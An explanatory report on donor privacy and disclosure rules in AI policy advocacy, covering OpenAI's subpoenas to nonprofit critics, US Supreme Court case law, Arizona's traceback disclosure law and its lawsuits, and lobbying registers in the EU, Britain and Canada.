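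OpenAI's suspicions about CANI show what can happen when an opponent has to guess who funds a group. CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI took the name as a sign of a link to Musk, whose car company is Tesla. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after a street.

### What the demands cost, and what the court did

The groups complained mainly about the burden of responding, and reported no loss of donors. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, according to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but he told Field that every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

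The demands also put former OpenAI employees at risk. The Midas Project had interviewed some of them in confidence for a report on the company. In a later interview quoted by Futurism, Johnston said OpenAI had asked for "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them." A former employee who talks to a watchdog probably has more to fear from OpenAI than most donors do.

Some OpenAI staff objected. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that the company should not do things "that make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

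In a federal lawsuit, a lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge. If the recipient objects in writing, the lawyer must ask a court to enforce it. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Encode refused to hand over any documents, on the grounds that Musk did not fund it. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said that the lawyers' exchanges had been civil, that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, and that the time for gathering evidence had run out.

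The court was already wary of how much OpenAI was asking for. In August 2025, a judge who had allowed the company to seek evidence about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope" of the requests. Later that month, a magistrate judge blocked further evidence-gathering on the bid and on any role Meta had played, saying it would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Neither decision settled whether a nonprofit had to name its donors. The groups that refused to name theirs therefore kept their lists private, but they still had to find lawyers.

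OpenAI also filed a complaint against CANI with California's Fair Political Practices Commission, accusing the group of breaking lobbying laws and hiding ties to Musk, according to NewsTalk 98.7's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. This was a better route than a subpoena, because a regulator can check whether a group owes the public any information without giving the group's whole donor list to the company it criticizes.

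### From the NAACP to First Choice

The constitutional protection for such lists grew out of a 1956 lawsuit in which Alabama's attorney general sought to expel the NAACP from the state for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state judge ordered the NAACP to produce its records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. It handed over almost all the other records but withheld the names of ordinary members, and the judge fined it $100,000 for doing so.

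In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling. The NAACP had evidence of reprisals against its members, and its membership list had little to do with whether the organization should have registered. Alabama argued that private citizens were responsible for any reprisals, but the Court answered that the state's order would make them possible. The Court left in place a 1928 decision that had let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership list, distinguishing that case because of the Klan's record of violence.

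*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned a law that applied to all federal campaigns, not just to one unpopular group. The Court said compelled disclosure must survive "exacting scrutiny" and ruled that this law did. It refused to give minor parties a blanket exemption, but said a group could win its own by showing a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would lead to threats, harassment or reprisals.

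The Socialist Workers Party won an exemption from Ohio's campaign disclosure law in 1982. It had about 60 members in the state, and it presented evidence of threatening phone calls, hate mail, police harassment and shots fired at one of its offices. Employers had fired 22 members nationwide in the year before the trial.

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down limits on spending but upheld disclosure requirements. It reasoned that disclosure does not stop anyone from speaking, and that voters have an interest in knowing who is talking about a candidate shortly before an election. It refused to limit disclosure to ads that urge people to vote a certain way. Citizens United had been naming its donors for years and offered no evidence that any had suffered for it.

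In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities raising money in the state to give its attorney general the same list of large donors they filed with the IRS. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year. The state said it needed the lists to investigate fraud, but the trial judge found that investigators hardly ever used them. California had also promised to keep the lists confidential, but accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online.

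The Court struck down the requirement 6 to 3. It held that exacting scrutiny includes narrow tailoring, meaning that a rule must fit the problem it addresses but doesn't have to be the least restrictive option. California could have asked for a charity's donor list when it had a reason to investigate that charity. The ruling covered every charity, including those whose donors didn't mind being named, so it protected donors much more broadly than the exemption in *Buckley*.

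*First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided on April 29, 2026, involved a subpoena to a religious nonprofit that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centers in New Jersey. In 2023, the state's attorney general demanded the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of its donors. Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026) explains that the state wanted to contact a sample of the donors to find out whether they had mistakenly believed the centers provided abortions. The subpoena covered up to ten years of records, according to an opinion piece, Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap* (2026).

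The Court ruled unanimously that the demand itself had injured First Choice, so the group could sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to order it to comply, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains. An official demand for donor information is "enough to discourage reasonable individuals from associating with a group", according to a passage quoted by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented First Choice.

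The ruling decided only who may sue, though supporters of donor privacy celebrated it as a major victory. Deseret News (2026) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch called the issue a "narrow question" and wrote that the Court was not deciding the merits of the lawsuit. The case went back to the lower court, where New Jersey could still win. The ruling also did not change the test for disclosure laws.

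### Why election disclosure usually survives

In practice, courts applying exacting scrutiny mostly ask whether the names would serve the government's purpose and whether the rule covers many more people than it needs to.

Suppose a state requires groups that spend $50,000 on ads about a candidate in the last 60 days of a campaign to name everyone who gave $1,000 or more for those ads. Voters can use the names before they vote, and the rule leaves out small donors and people who gave for other reasons. Now suppose the state collects the names of large donors to every charity, including food banks and museums, in case a charity turns out to be fraudulent. Investigators would have no use for nearly all of those names.

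California's rule was harder to defend because the donor lists were supposed to be confidential. The state couldn't argue that they informed the public, so it had to rely on their value to investigators, which was slight. A published list can be easier to justify than a confidential one, even though it exposes donors to more people.

Two appeals court rulings since *Bonta* show that whether a state can enforce a donor disclosure law depends heavily on the law's details. In 2021, a court in Boston upheld a Rhode Island law that requires groups buying election ads to name their larger donors. Donors could avoid being named by agreeing with the group that it would not use their money for the ads. In 2023, a court in Denver ruled for a gun rights group that Wyoming had fined for not naming its donors. Wyoming's law was vague about which gifts counted as related to an ad and gave the group no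 clear way to separate that money from the rest. Donors can also challenge disclosure laws under state constitutions, as opponents of Arizona's law on tracing political money did.

Lobbying disclosure has a strong legal basis too. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a duty on paid lobbyists to register and report their contributors, because members of Congress can't judge the pressure on them without knowing who is behind it. The Court avoided constitutional problems by reading the law to cover only direct contact with Congress. The manufacturers' association later challenged the duty to name active coalition members and lost.

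The Supreme Court has said much less about donors to groups that publish research, train congressional fellows or run issue ads far from an election. This work is a large part of AI advocacy. A rule that made every group that takes a position on AI publish all its donors would be closer to California's blanket demand than to election disclosure. A rule limited to large gifts for specific lobbying or advertising would be easier to defend.

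### A state's demand, a company's subpoena and a general law

Although the First Amendment restricts governments rather than companies, judges apply some of its protection to subpoenas in private lawsuits because courts can punish people who ignore them. Under *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, a 2010 ruling from the federal appeals court that covers California, a group must first show that handing over the information would probably discourage people from joining or supporting it. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant to the case, that its request is carefully tailored, and that it can't get the information elsewhere.

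| | General disclosure law | State demand to one group | Private litigant's subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Naming donors to a super PAC | New Jersey and First Choice | OpenAI and Encode |
| **Who gets the names** | Usually everyone | Officials | The opponent's lawyers, sometimes under a confidentiality order |
| **Who has to comply** | Everyone the law covers | The group under investigation | Whoever the litigant chooses |
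| **Main legal protection** | Exacting scrutiny, and exemptions for threatened groups | Exacting scrutiny, and now a quicker route to federal court | Limits on relevance and burden, and the *Perry* test |

Under *Perry*, OpenAI would have had trouble getting Encode's full donor list, because it could have asked Musk about any gifts and most of the other names would have been irrelevant. Its narrower request about money from Musk had a better chance. Page criticized the subpoenas but accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims gave it a right to relevant evidence from third parties if the requests were well founded and narrow.

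*First Choice* would not have changed much for Encode, because OpenAI's lawsuit was already in federal court. The group New Jersey subpoenaed, by contrast, might have had to argue its constitutional claim in state court first. But nonprofits will probably cite the Court's statement about discouraging donors when they object to private subpoenas.

A general law also gives donors fair warning. Someone considering a gift to a super PAC can find out beforehand that it will become public, and decide not to give. Someone who gave $200 to the Midas Project in 2024 had no reason to expect that OpenAI would ask for their name a year later. A general law would also apply to OpenAI as well as its critics. A company that can choose whom to subpoena will tend to choose its opponents, just as some governments have used foreign agent laws mainly against their own opponents.

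### How strong is the evidence of a chilling effect?

Some people have suffered for being identified as supporters of a cause. The best-documented recent cases involve Proposition 8, the 2008 California ballot measure against same-sex marriage. The state published the names and employers of people who gave $100 or more, and opponents put the information on an online map. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter from the disclosure ruling in *Citizens United*, described death threats, property damage and a theater director who resigned after artists objected to his $1,000 donation. In 2014, Brendan Eich stepped down as chief executive of Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, after less than two weeks of criticism over his $1,000 donation to the campaign for the measure.

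Some of the harms in these cases, such as death threats, are crimes, while others, such as boycotts and public complaints, are forms of political speech. A federal judge refused to exempt the Proposition 8 campaign from disclosure in 2011, partly because the reported incidents were few for a movement that had won millions of votes. That sensibly distinguishes the campaign from the Socialist Workers Party, but it would not reassure someone who had been threatened.

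We also can't tell from the cases how many other people kept quiet. Surveys suggest the number could be large, but when states made contributions more visible, few existing donors to state candidates stopped giving.

Neither result applies directly to AI policy groups. Candidates attract many small donors, who rarely face a powerful opponent. A small advocacy group may depend on a few donors, so losing one could mean laying off staff even if 95 percent of donors didn't care about being named. Its supporters may also work in the industry it criticizes. An engineer at an AI company who gives $500 to a group campaigning against that company risks more than most people who give to a state candidate. Some researchers at leading AI companies have given to the safety side's super PACs under their own names, so the risk doesn't deter everyone.

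Courts don't require this kind of measurement. In *First Choice*, the justices relied on the group's allegations, sworn statements, earlier cases and reasonable inferences. That makes sense when deciding whether a group may sue, since a group shouldn't have to lose its donors first. So a ruling for a nonprofit doesn't prove that many people have stopped giving.

The subpoenas are better evidence of a chilling effect on organizations than on donors. Johnston could not get insurance, and a similar group might now avoid criticizing OpenAI because it can't afford a lawyer. But Encode kept working on SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and its public complaint drew far more attention to the subpoenas. Calvin waited to complain publicly until the governor had signed the bill because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from it.

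### Protection for the wealthy

Critics of the recent rulings argue that rich donors are using a protection the Court created for a persecuted minority. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her *Bonta* dissent that the NAACP's members had faced violence in the segregated South, but the Court was now giving the same protection to donors happy to see their names on the walls of the organizations they support. The foundation that brought the case belongs to billionaire Charles Koch's political network.

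But the foundation presented evidence that its supporters had faced bomb threats, stalking and violence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which has been separate from the NAACP since 1957, both supported its challenge. In *First Choice*, the Court noted that the groups warning about compelled disclosure ranged from the ACLU to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, according to National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *NTUF Brief Cited in Donor Privacy Victory at Supreme Court*. Groups with unpopular views on either side might need the same protection under a hostile government.

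But these replies justify protecting people in danger, and that danger does not grow with the size of the gift. If anything, someone who can give $25 million is harder to fire and better able to pay for lawyers and security than someone who gives $500. The public also has more reason to know about the larger gift, because it can pay for much more advocacy. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, under rules that made their names public. A donor who gave the same amount to a 501(c)(4) on either side could stay anonymous without showing any risk.

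*Buckley* offers a way to protect vulnerable donors without hiding everyone else, but the group must prove that it needs an exemption. A new organization may have no history of harassment to cite, so the Court said in 1976 that new parties could rely on evidence of threats against people or organizations with similar views. A recently founded AI watchdog could use the same kind of evidence. OpenAI's subpoenas might help the watchdog show that opponents want its donors' names, but it would still need evidence that those donors would probably face reprisals.

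## Arizona's law tracing political money to its original source

In November 2022, Arizona voters approved Proposition 211, the Voters' Right to Know Act. It won 72 percent of the vote and carried all 15 counties, according to 12News, a Phoenix television station. The act requires groups that buy election ads to name the people and businesses that first earned the money, even if it passed through several other organizations on the way. This approach is called traceback disclosure. Federal election law has no equivalent, so the public record of the AI safety network's money mostly stops at Public First Action.

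### Who has to report, and how fast

The Act applies to any person or organization that spends more than $50,000 on campaign media in statewide races during a two-year election cycle, or more than $25,000 in other state and local races. Under the Arizona Legislature's *16-971. Definitions*, a group must count spending by organizations it controls, so it can't stay below these thresholds by splitting its ads among subsidiaries.

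Campaign media covers more than the FEC's two categories of ads. It includes messages about ballot measures and recalls, ads that praise or attack a candidate within six months of an election, and ads that merely mention a candidate from 90 days before the primary until the general election. It also includes online ads, as well as polling and research for an ad. It excludes news stories, books and nonpartisan voter registration drives.

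The law exempts political committees that take no more than $20,000 from any one source in an election cycle, individuals who spend only personal money, and companies that spend only their own business income. In the last two cases the spender is the original source, and other Arizona laws already require whoever pays for an ad to identify themselves on it.

| Amount | What the group buying the ads must do |
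|---|---|
| More than $2,500 from an original source | Keep a record of the source and the money's path for five years, and show it to the state on request |
| More than $5,000 from an original source | Name the source in a public report |
| More than $5,000 passed on by an intermediary | Name the intermediary as well |
| $10,000 or more paid to a vendor | Name the vendor and the purpose of the payment |
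| The three largest original sources above $5,000 | Name them on the ads |

The deadlines are short. Under the Arizona Legislature's *16-973. Disclosure reports; exceptions*, a group files its first report within five days of reaching the spending threshold. Each further $25,000 it spends on statewide races, or $15,000 on others, requires an update within three days if anything has changed. (Political committees and parties can mostly keep to their regular filing schedule until the last 20 days before an election.)

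A source can stay unnamed in reports and ads by showing the state a reasonable probability that disclosure would put the source or the source's family at serious risk of physical harm. This exemption is narrower than the one in *Buckley*, which also covers harassment and other reprisals. An engineer who might lose a job over a donation would not qualify and would need a court order to keep their name private.

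### The donor's right to opt out

Before a group spends a donor's money on campaign media, the donor must receive written notice that the group may do so and that the donor's name may become public. The Arizona Legislature's *16-972. Campaign media spending; transfer records; written notice; donor opt-out* gives the donor 21 days to opt out. The group can't spend the money on campaign media during that time unless the donor agrees in writing, which the donor can do when making the gift. If the donor opts out, the group may keep the money but must use it for something else.

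Under the old FEC regulation, a donor who gave no instructions stayed anonymous. In Arizona, a group can spend the money of a donor who ignores the opt-out notice, but it has to name that donor if the gift is large enough. Donors who want to stay anonymous have to opt out, and the group then can't spend their money on ads.

However, a donor who opts out can still free other money for ads, as Anthropic's restricted gifts may have done for Public First Action. Suppose a policy group raises $1 million from one person who opts out and $300,000 from 100 people who give $3,000 each. It can pay its staff with the $1 million and spend the $300,000 on ads. Its disclosure report would name no donors, because none of the 100 gave more than $5,000.

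### A founder, a company and two nonprofits

Suppose the founder of an AI company wants to defeat a statewide ballot measure on AI, preferably without voters knowing she is involved. She puts $400,000 of her own money into a limited liability company she set up for this purpose. That company donates the money to Nonprofit A, which gives it to Nonprofit B, which spends all of it on television ads.

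Only Nonprofit B buys ads, so most of the work falls on it:

1. It notifies Nonprofit A in writing that it may use the money for campaign media, then waits 21 days or gets written consent sooner.
2. It asks Nonprofit A in writing where the money came from. Nonprofit A has ten days to identify the founder as the source and the company as an intermediary, with the amounts.
3. It keeps this information in its records for five years.
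4. Within five days of spending its first $50,000, it files a report with the Secretary of State. The report gives the founder's name, address, occupation and employer, and lists the company and Nonprofit A as intermediaries.
5. It names the founder on its ads as one of its largest original donors.

Viewers would then see the founder's name without looking anything up, and a reporter could use the report to follow the money through each step. A federal super PAC's report would list only Nonprofit A.

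If the company earned the money by selling software, the company would be the original source instead, because the Act defines original money as either an individual's personal money or a business's income. Voters would see the company's name and not the founder's, even if she owned all of it and made the decision herself. The law is harder to apply to a startup funded by investors. Business income means money from commercial transactions in the ordinary course of a "trade, business or investments", and it isn't obvious whether a round of venture capital qualifies.

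### When nobody asks

The second step is the weakest part of this process. In *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), the Arizona Supreme Court majority noted that Nonprofit A would have to reveal its sources only if Nonprofit B asked in writing, and that nothing expressly requires Nonprofit B to ask. The majority called this curious because someone who donates goods or services instead of cash must provide the same information with the gift, without being asked.

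A donor that itself spends enough on ads to be covered by the Act must also hand over its records without being asked. The gap therefore affects cash from organizations that buy few ads of their own, including many intermediaries.

There is a good argument that Nonprofit B has to ask anyway. It must report, under penalty of perjury, everyone who gave more than $5,000 "directly or indirectly". It may rely on what its donors tell it unless it has reason to think the information is false, but if it never asks, it has no such information to rely on. Under *Arizona Regulations § R2-20-813 Transactions and Structuring*, someone who relies on another person's records must show that doing so was reasonable, and must not refuse to consider evidence that the records are misleading. Even so, the state would have to persuade a court that a duty to ask exists before it could collect a fine for violating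 it.

The duty to answer also seems to cover only those who donate directly to the group buying the ads. Nonprofit A donated to that group, Nonprofit B, so it must identify the company and the founder if asked. But the company gave to Nonprofit A, and the Act doesn't expressly require it to tell Nonprofit A whose money it was.

A second gap is that the statute requires that "the donor must be notified in writing" but does not specify who must notify people further up the chain. Opponents of the Act warned that if someone gave to a church and the church passed the money to a political group, the state would publish the name of a person who had never heard of the ads. The court answered that the Act requires a group to name donors, including those several steps back, only if they had notice and a chance to opt out.

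That protects the churchgoer, but it could also protect the founder. If nobody sends her a notice, Nonprofit B does not have to name her. The court left it to state regulators or later cases to decide who must notify her. The state's rules allow someone other than the group buying the ads to give the notice, so the company or Nonprofit A could do it, but neither is required to. If Nonprofit B is allowed to spend money whose original donor never received a notice, everyone in the chain has a reason not to send her one, but otherwise they gain nothing by keeping her uninformed.

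### Three lawsuits

Opponents have challenged the Act in three separate lawsuits, and almost all of it has survived so far.

Two conservative nonprofits, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Arizona Free Enterprise Club, brought the first lawsuit with two anonymous donors. They relied on the Arizona constitution, which guarantees that every person may "freely speak, write, and publish" and protects people's private affairs. Lower courts dismissed the case. On June 29, 2026, the state Supreme Court upheld most of the dismissal but sent one claim back for further proceedings.

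The majority created an Arizona test instead of using exacting scrutiny, the federal test. A challenger must first point to a concrete burden, such as a credible risk of threats. The state must then show that the disclosure rule meaningfully furthers election integrity or transparency and does not unreasonably burden speech. The nonprofits had described only their own experiences, and the majority said this could not justify striking down the law for everyone. Donors to campaigns about city bonds or budgets, for example, have little reason to fear retaliation.

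Both sides also argued about history. In 1901, before it became a state, Arizona required party committees to report who gave them money, and in 1917 the legislature banned anonymous advertising about ballot measures. The majority took these laws as evidence that early Arizonans did not think free speech included a right to fund campaigns secretly.

Three of the seven justices dissented in part. According to the majority's account, they thought the constitution protects anonymous gifts to groups other than candidates and campaign committees. They also argued that only an opt-in system, in which a group needs the donor's permission first, would adequately protect donors. The 21-day wait, they added, could prevent a group from speaking in the last weeks of a campaign. The majority replied that a group can avoid the wait by asking for consent on its donation form. That should work for new gifts,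 but it helps less if a group decides in mid-October to spend money it raised for another purpose and can't reach its donors quickly.

The surviving claim is that the Act violates the free speech rights of these particular plaintiffs, because people will stop donating if they fear harassment. In its summary of the ruling, the Arizona Supreme Court (2026) stressed that it had not decided whether they would win. The trial judge had found their evidence thin. KJZZ (2024) reported his finding that the Center for Arizona Policy had shown "20 or so nasty comments in nearly 30 years of public advocacy". He also noted that a political committee linked to the Free Enterprise Club had named its donors since 2006, and that the club had no evidence that anyone had harassed them. If the plaintiffs win, the court will probably exempt them from the law and leave the rest of it in force.

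State legislative leaders brought the second lawsuit, arguing that the Act gave too much power to the Citizens Clean Elections Commission, which enforces it. On February 17, 2026, Judge Greg Como struck down one provision, which barred the legislature from limiting the Commission's rules and enforcement. The ruling, reprinted in the Commission's *Notice of Public Meeting and Possible Executive Session* (2026), left the disclosure duties in place. The legislative leaders appealed a week later. In March, the Act's defenders asked Como to narrow the ruling, and the Commission considered its own appeal.

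Americans for Prosperity and its related foundation, which had won the *Bonta* case, brought the third lawsuit in federal court. The foundation objects that the Act could expose people "who had no knowledge of the communications they supposedly support." The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona dismissed the case, *Americans for Prosperity v. Meyer*, in 2024 but gave the groups a limited chance to revise it. A federal appeals court upheld the Act on September 30, 2026, according to Fischer's *Appeals court upholds Arizona's anti-dark-money law* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center, which is closely tied to the defense of the Act, welcomed the decision in *Federal Court Upholds Landmark Campaign Finance Transparency Law in Arizona* as confirmation that traceback rules are constitutional. A different federal appeals court had upheld New Mexico's disclosure law, which also has an opt-out,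 in 2025.

### What the first reports revealed

Groups began filing reports in 2024. By mid-September 2025, the state had posted 204, according to the Arizona Agenda, a political newsletter. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Voters Right to Know Act (VRKA) Reporting* lists another 25 from 12 groups, dated between September 12, 2025 and July 8, 2026. The filers include the state's Democratic and Republican parties, a chamber of commerce committee and the progressive Open Society Action Fund.

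Nobody appears to have counted how many original sources these reports list. The number of reports is a poor substitute, because a group that spends $400,000 on a statewide race in steps of $25,000 could file 15 reports that all list the same donor.

The notices on ads have produced the clearest results. In 2024, a roadside sign urged voters to keep two state Supreme Court justices, Clint Bolick and Kathryn King. The sponsor was the Judicial Independence Defense PAC, a name that reveals little. But the Arizona Agenda's *The dark money nesting doll* explains that the sign also had to name the committee's top three donors: Robson Walton, an heir to the Walmart fortune; Randy Kendrick, a conservative activist whose husband owns the Arizona Diamondbacks baseball team; and the billionaire investor Jeff Yass. Voters could therefore see who was paying to keep the justices on the court. (Bolick and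 King were later two of the three partial dissenters in the case about the Act.)

The reports have often been less helpful. Arizona Taxpayers for a Secure Border named three individuals who had given a total of $40,000, but it also listed $50,000 from GatorPAC LLC, a federal political committee based in Mississippi, without naming that committee's donors. A determined reader could look them up in FEC records, but the Arizona report was supposed to make that search unnecessary.

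Other groups say all their money came from donors who gave $5,000 or less. A complaint accused Opportunity Arizona, a Democratic advocacy group, of leaving its top donors off attack ads. The Commission's director, Tom Collins, dismissed the complaint because the group said it had no original donors above the threshold. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check. The Commission could check at least part of the claim, because groups must keep records of sources above $2,500 and show them to the Commission on request.

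Technical problems have also delayed the publication of some reports. In July 2024, the Secretary of State's office had received reports that it could not yet post online (KJZZ, 2024). A three-day filing deadline does little for voters if the office does not publish the reports during the campaign.

### Who enforces it

On paper, the Commission has strong powers. The Arizona Legislature's *16-974. Citizens clean elections commission; powers and duties; rules* lets it issue subpoenas, hold hearings and impose fines. Fines range from one to three times the undisclosed contribution, so hiding the founder's $400,000 could bring a fine of $400,000 to $1.2 million. The Arizona Legislature's *16-975. Structured transactions prohibited* bans people from arranging donations to evade the reporting rules, such as by splitting a large gift among several groups to stay under $5,000 at each.

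In practice, the Commission waits for complaints. Terry Goddard, a former state attorney general who helped write the Act, told the Arizona Agenda that the drafters did not think voters would support "a new police agency" and that they expected journalists and rival candidates to do most of the checking. By mid-September 2025, the Commission had received eight complaints. Collins had dismissed six and had not yet sent any to the commissioners for a decision.

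The other two concerned Turning Point Action, the campaign arm of the conservative group Turning Point USA. One alleged that it had hidden the source of money it spent supporting Representative Andy Biggs for governor. Four days before the complainant filed an updated version, Turning Point Action reported more than $400,000 in campaign media spending for Biggs and listed no donors. The empty donor list does not prove a violation, since the money could have come from small gifts or from the group's own business income. An audit could settle the question, but Collins said that a vote to audit any group's filings would immediately lead to a lawsuit.

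Enforcement therefore depends on people with a reason to complain, mostly political opponents. At least three of the eight complaints came from one conservative consultant and targeted progressive groups, while a liberal committee filed the one about Biggs. Opponents may notice suspicious ads quickly, but they can't see the private records that would show whether a group has named the right person. In May 2026, the Citizens Clean Elections Commission (2026) was still discussing its procedures for handling complaints under the Act.

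### Did secret spending fall, or did it move?

There doesn't yet seem to be a good study of how the Act has affected political giving. The Arizona Supreme Court observed that donors continue to make large gifts in the state, which suggests that the Act has not stopped political giving. But this doesn't show how much donors would have given without the Act, or whether the most secretive ones stopped giving.

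The lawsuit contains only predictions about how groups would respond to the law. The Center for Arizona Policy said it was "considering" giving up campaign media, and the Free Enterprise Club said it was likely to. Both were suing to overturn the law, so researchers would need to check what they actually spent.

The 2026 election should allow a better test. Like the 2022 election, which took place before groups had to file reports, it includes a race for governor, so the two are easier to compare with each other than with the 2024 presidential election. Commercial advertising records from Arizona and similar states could show whether groups that don't normally name their donors bought fewer ads, and whether more money went to places the Act doesn't cover.

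The Act does not cover federal races, so it would not have applied to the two AI networks' spending on congressional campaigns, even for ads shown in Arizona. If Public First Action had spent $300,000 on the governor's race instead, it would have had to trace the money to its original donors.

The Act also does not cover lobbying or issue advocacy unconnected to an election. If a group spent $500,000 in February 2027 on ads asking Arizonans to call their state senators about an AI bill, without promoting or attacking anyone, the Act would not require it to name any donors. If the group ran the same ads in September 2028 and mentioned a senator on the ballot, it would have to name everyone who had given more than $5,000 toward the ads.

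## Lobbying registers in Europe and Canada, and rules on foreign funding

Arizona's law leaves out groups that press legislators about a bill when no election is near. A lobbying register, a public list of who tries to influence officials, can cover this work. The European Union's register is the most relevant to AI, because the EU adopted a broad AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, and companies that lobby on it report under different financial rules from nonprofits. Britain's register covers far fewer lobbyists. Canada's is more useful for seeing which officials lobbyists contact.

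| | EU | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who registers** | Companies, trade associations, consultancies, nonprofits and think tanks | Consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a client | Consultants, and organizations whose own staff lobby enough |
| **Money** | Lobbying costs for companies; budget and largest contributors for nonprofits | None | Government funding received, but not lobbying costs |
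| **Contacts with officials** | Many officials publish their meetings | Ministers' meetings appear in separate government records | Lobbyists report contacts monthly and name the officials |
| **Main penalty** | Removal from the register for up to two years | Fines of up to £7,500 | Fines of up to C$200,000, or up to two years in prison |

### How the EU register works

The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* set up the current register, which is only indirectly mandatory. No law requires organizations to join, but the EU's institutions refuse certain kinds of access to those that haven't.

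Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), three officials who help run the EU's lobbying register, explain in *Transparency in European Public Affairs* that its rules are stricter at some institutions than at others. Members of the European Commission, their close advisers and Commission managers may meet only registered lobbyists, and must publish minutes within two weeks. Lobbyists must register to get a pass to the European Parliament or speak at its hearings, but members of Parliament can meet unregistered lobbyists, although the rules advise against it. At the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, the rule on meetings covers only the most senior officials. Each country decides whether to apply the rules to its own diplomatic mission in Brussels.

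An AI company could therefore stay off the register and still lobby some of the people who vote on EU laws. In 2024, the EU's auditors found loopholes that let the institutions apply the agreement differently, according to The Brussels Times' *EU funding to NGOs lacks transparency, says EU watchdog*.

The EU definition of lobbying is much broader than the American one. It includes grassroots campaigns, open letters, opinion polls and research if the aim is to influence EU policy, and it has no equivalent of the US 20 percent test. It excludes answers to an institution's specific request for facts, and individuals who act alone in a purely personal capacity.

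What an organization must reveal about money depends on whose interests it represents:

- Companies and trade associations estimate their yearly lobbying costs within a band, such as €1,000,000 to €1,249,999. They also name each consultancy they hire, with a band for its cost.
- Consultancies list their clients, the revenue band for each one, and the legislation involved.
- Organizations that do not represent commercial interests report their total budget and their main types of funding. They must also name anyone who contributed more than 10 percent of the budget, with the amount, if the contribution was above €10,000.

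This makes some sense. A company usually pays for its own lobbying, so the public mainly needs to know how much it spends, but a nonprofit spends other people's money, so the public needs to know who its funders are.

Trade associations don't fit this scheme well, because they also spend money provided by others. They must list their members but not what each one paid. The register would show if a foundation provided 60 percent of a nonprofit's budget, but not if a single AI company provided the same share of a trade association's.

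The 10 percent rule also favors large nonprofits. A nonprofit with a budget of €200,000 must name a donor who gave €25,000, while one with a budget of €10 million can omit a donor who gave €900,000. The IRS's 2 percent rule for large charities has a similar flaw. The EU register also does not trace money to its original source.

### A think tank that lost its registration

The most serious penalty is removal from the register, which can come with a ban on registering again for between 20 working days and two years. The agreement does not provide for fines. The register's staff can also suspend an entry during an investigation. Navarro and colleagues report that the staff checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries in 2024.

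In 2026, they suspended MCC Brussels, a think tank closely tied to the party of Hungary's former prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained in 2025 that MCC Brussels was not disclosing its budget or funders. The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions* reports that the think tank updated its entry four months into the investigation, revealing an annual budget of €6.3 million.

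MCC Brussels denied wrongdoing and called the suspension an attempt to "marginalise and silence" it. Corporate Europe Observatory replied that the think tank was only being held to the same standards as everyone else. The rule applies to groups of every political view, which is a good answer to the charge of persecution. But an opponent's complaint started the case, as in Arizona, so some groups may still face more scrutiny than others under the same rule.

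The case is also a rare example of a disclosure rule visibly changing what an organization revealed. The change did not require a fine, perhaps because a Brussels think tank needs access to the institutions more than it needs to keep its budget secret. The threat of losing access would be weaker for a group that mostly publishes research or buys ads. MCC Brussels said it would keep publishing, holding conferences and engaging with the institutions.

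### Britain's consultants and Canada's eight hours

The British register omits lobbyists who work directly for the company or group they represent. An AI company that sends its own head of policy to see a minister does not have to register, but a consultant hired to do the same does, provided the consultant is registered for value-added tax. The consultant has to name the client but not the policy discussed or the fee.

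British governments have argued that the public can find lobbying missing from the register in published lists of ministers' meetings. Transparency International UK's *Submission to the post-legislative review*, written when the register was about six years old, tested this on housing policy. Only three of the 48 registered consultants with housing clients appeared in the meeting lists, and only three of the 903 entries in its analysis of housing meetings matched the register. Departments sometimes took nearly a year to publish the lists, and often gave a meeting's purpose as "introductory meeting" or "general meeting".

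Tobacco lobbying shows how much the design of a register matters. *The UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2023* found no tobacco lobbying in the British register but several cases in Scotland's, which covers paid face-to-face lobbying, including by video, of members of the Scottish Parliament and other officials. The comparison isn't exact because the two registers cover different officials, but an industry's absence from a register doesn't show that it isn't lobbying.

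Canada recently lowered the threshold at which organizations must register lobbying by their own staff. They previously had to register if lobbying took up 20 percent of an employee's duties, or about 32 hours a month, according to Mondaq's *Not Your Usual Ottawa Cutback*. Since January 19, 2026, the threshold has been eight hours in any four weeks, under the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Significant part of duties registration threshold for organizations and corporations*.

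An organization must add up the time of all its employees, including preparation and appeals to the public. In the Commissioner's example, one employee spends three hours on a letter to an official, two others spend a combined three hours on an information package, and four people attend a half-hour meeting. The total is eight hours, so the organization has to register, although each person spent less than half a working day on lobbying.

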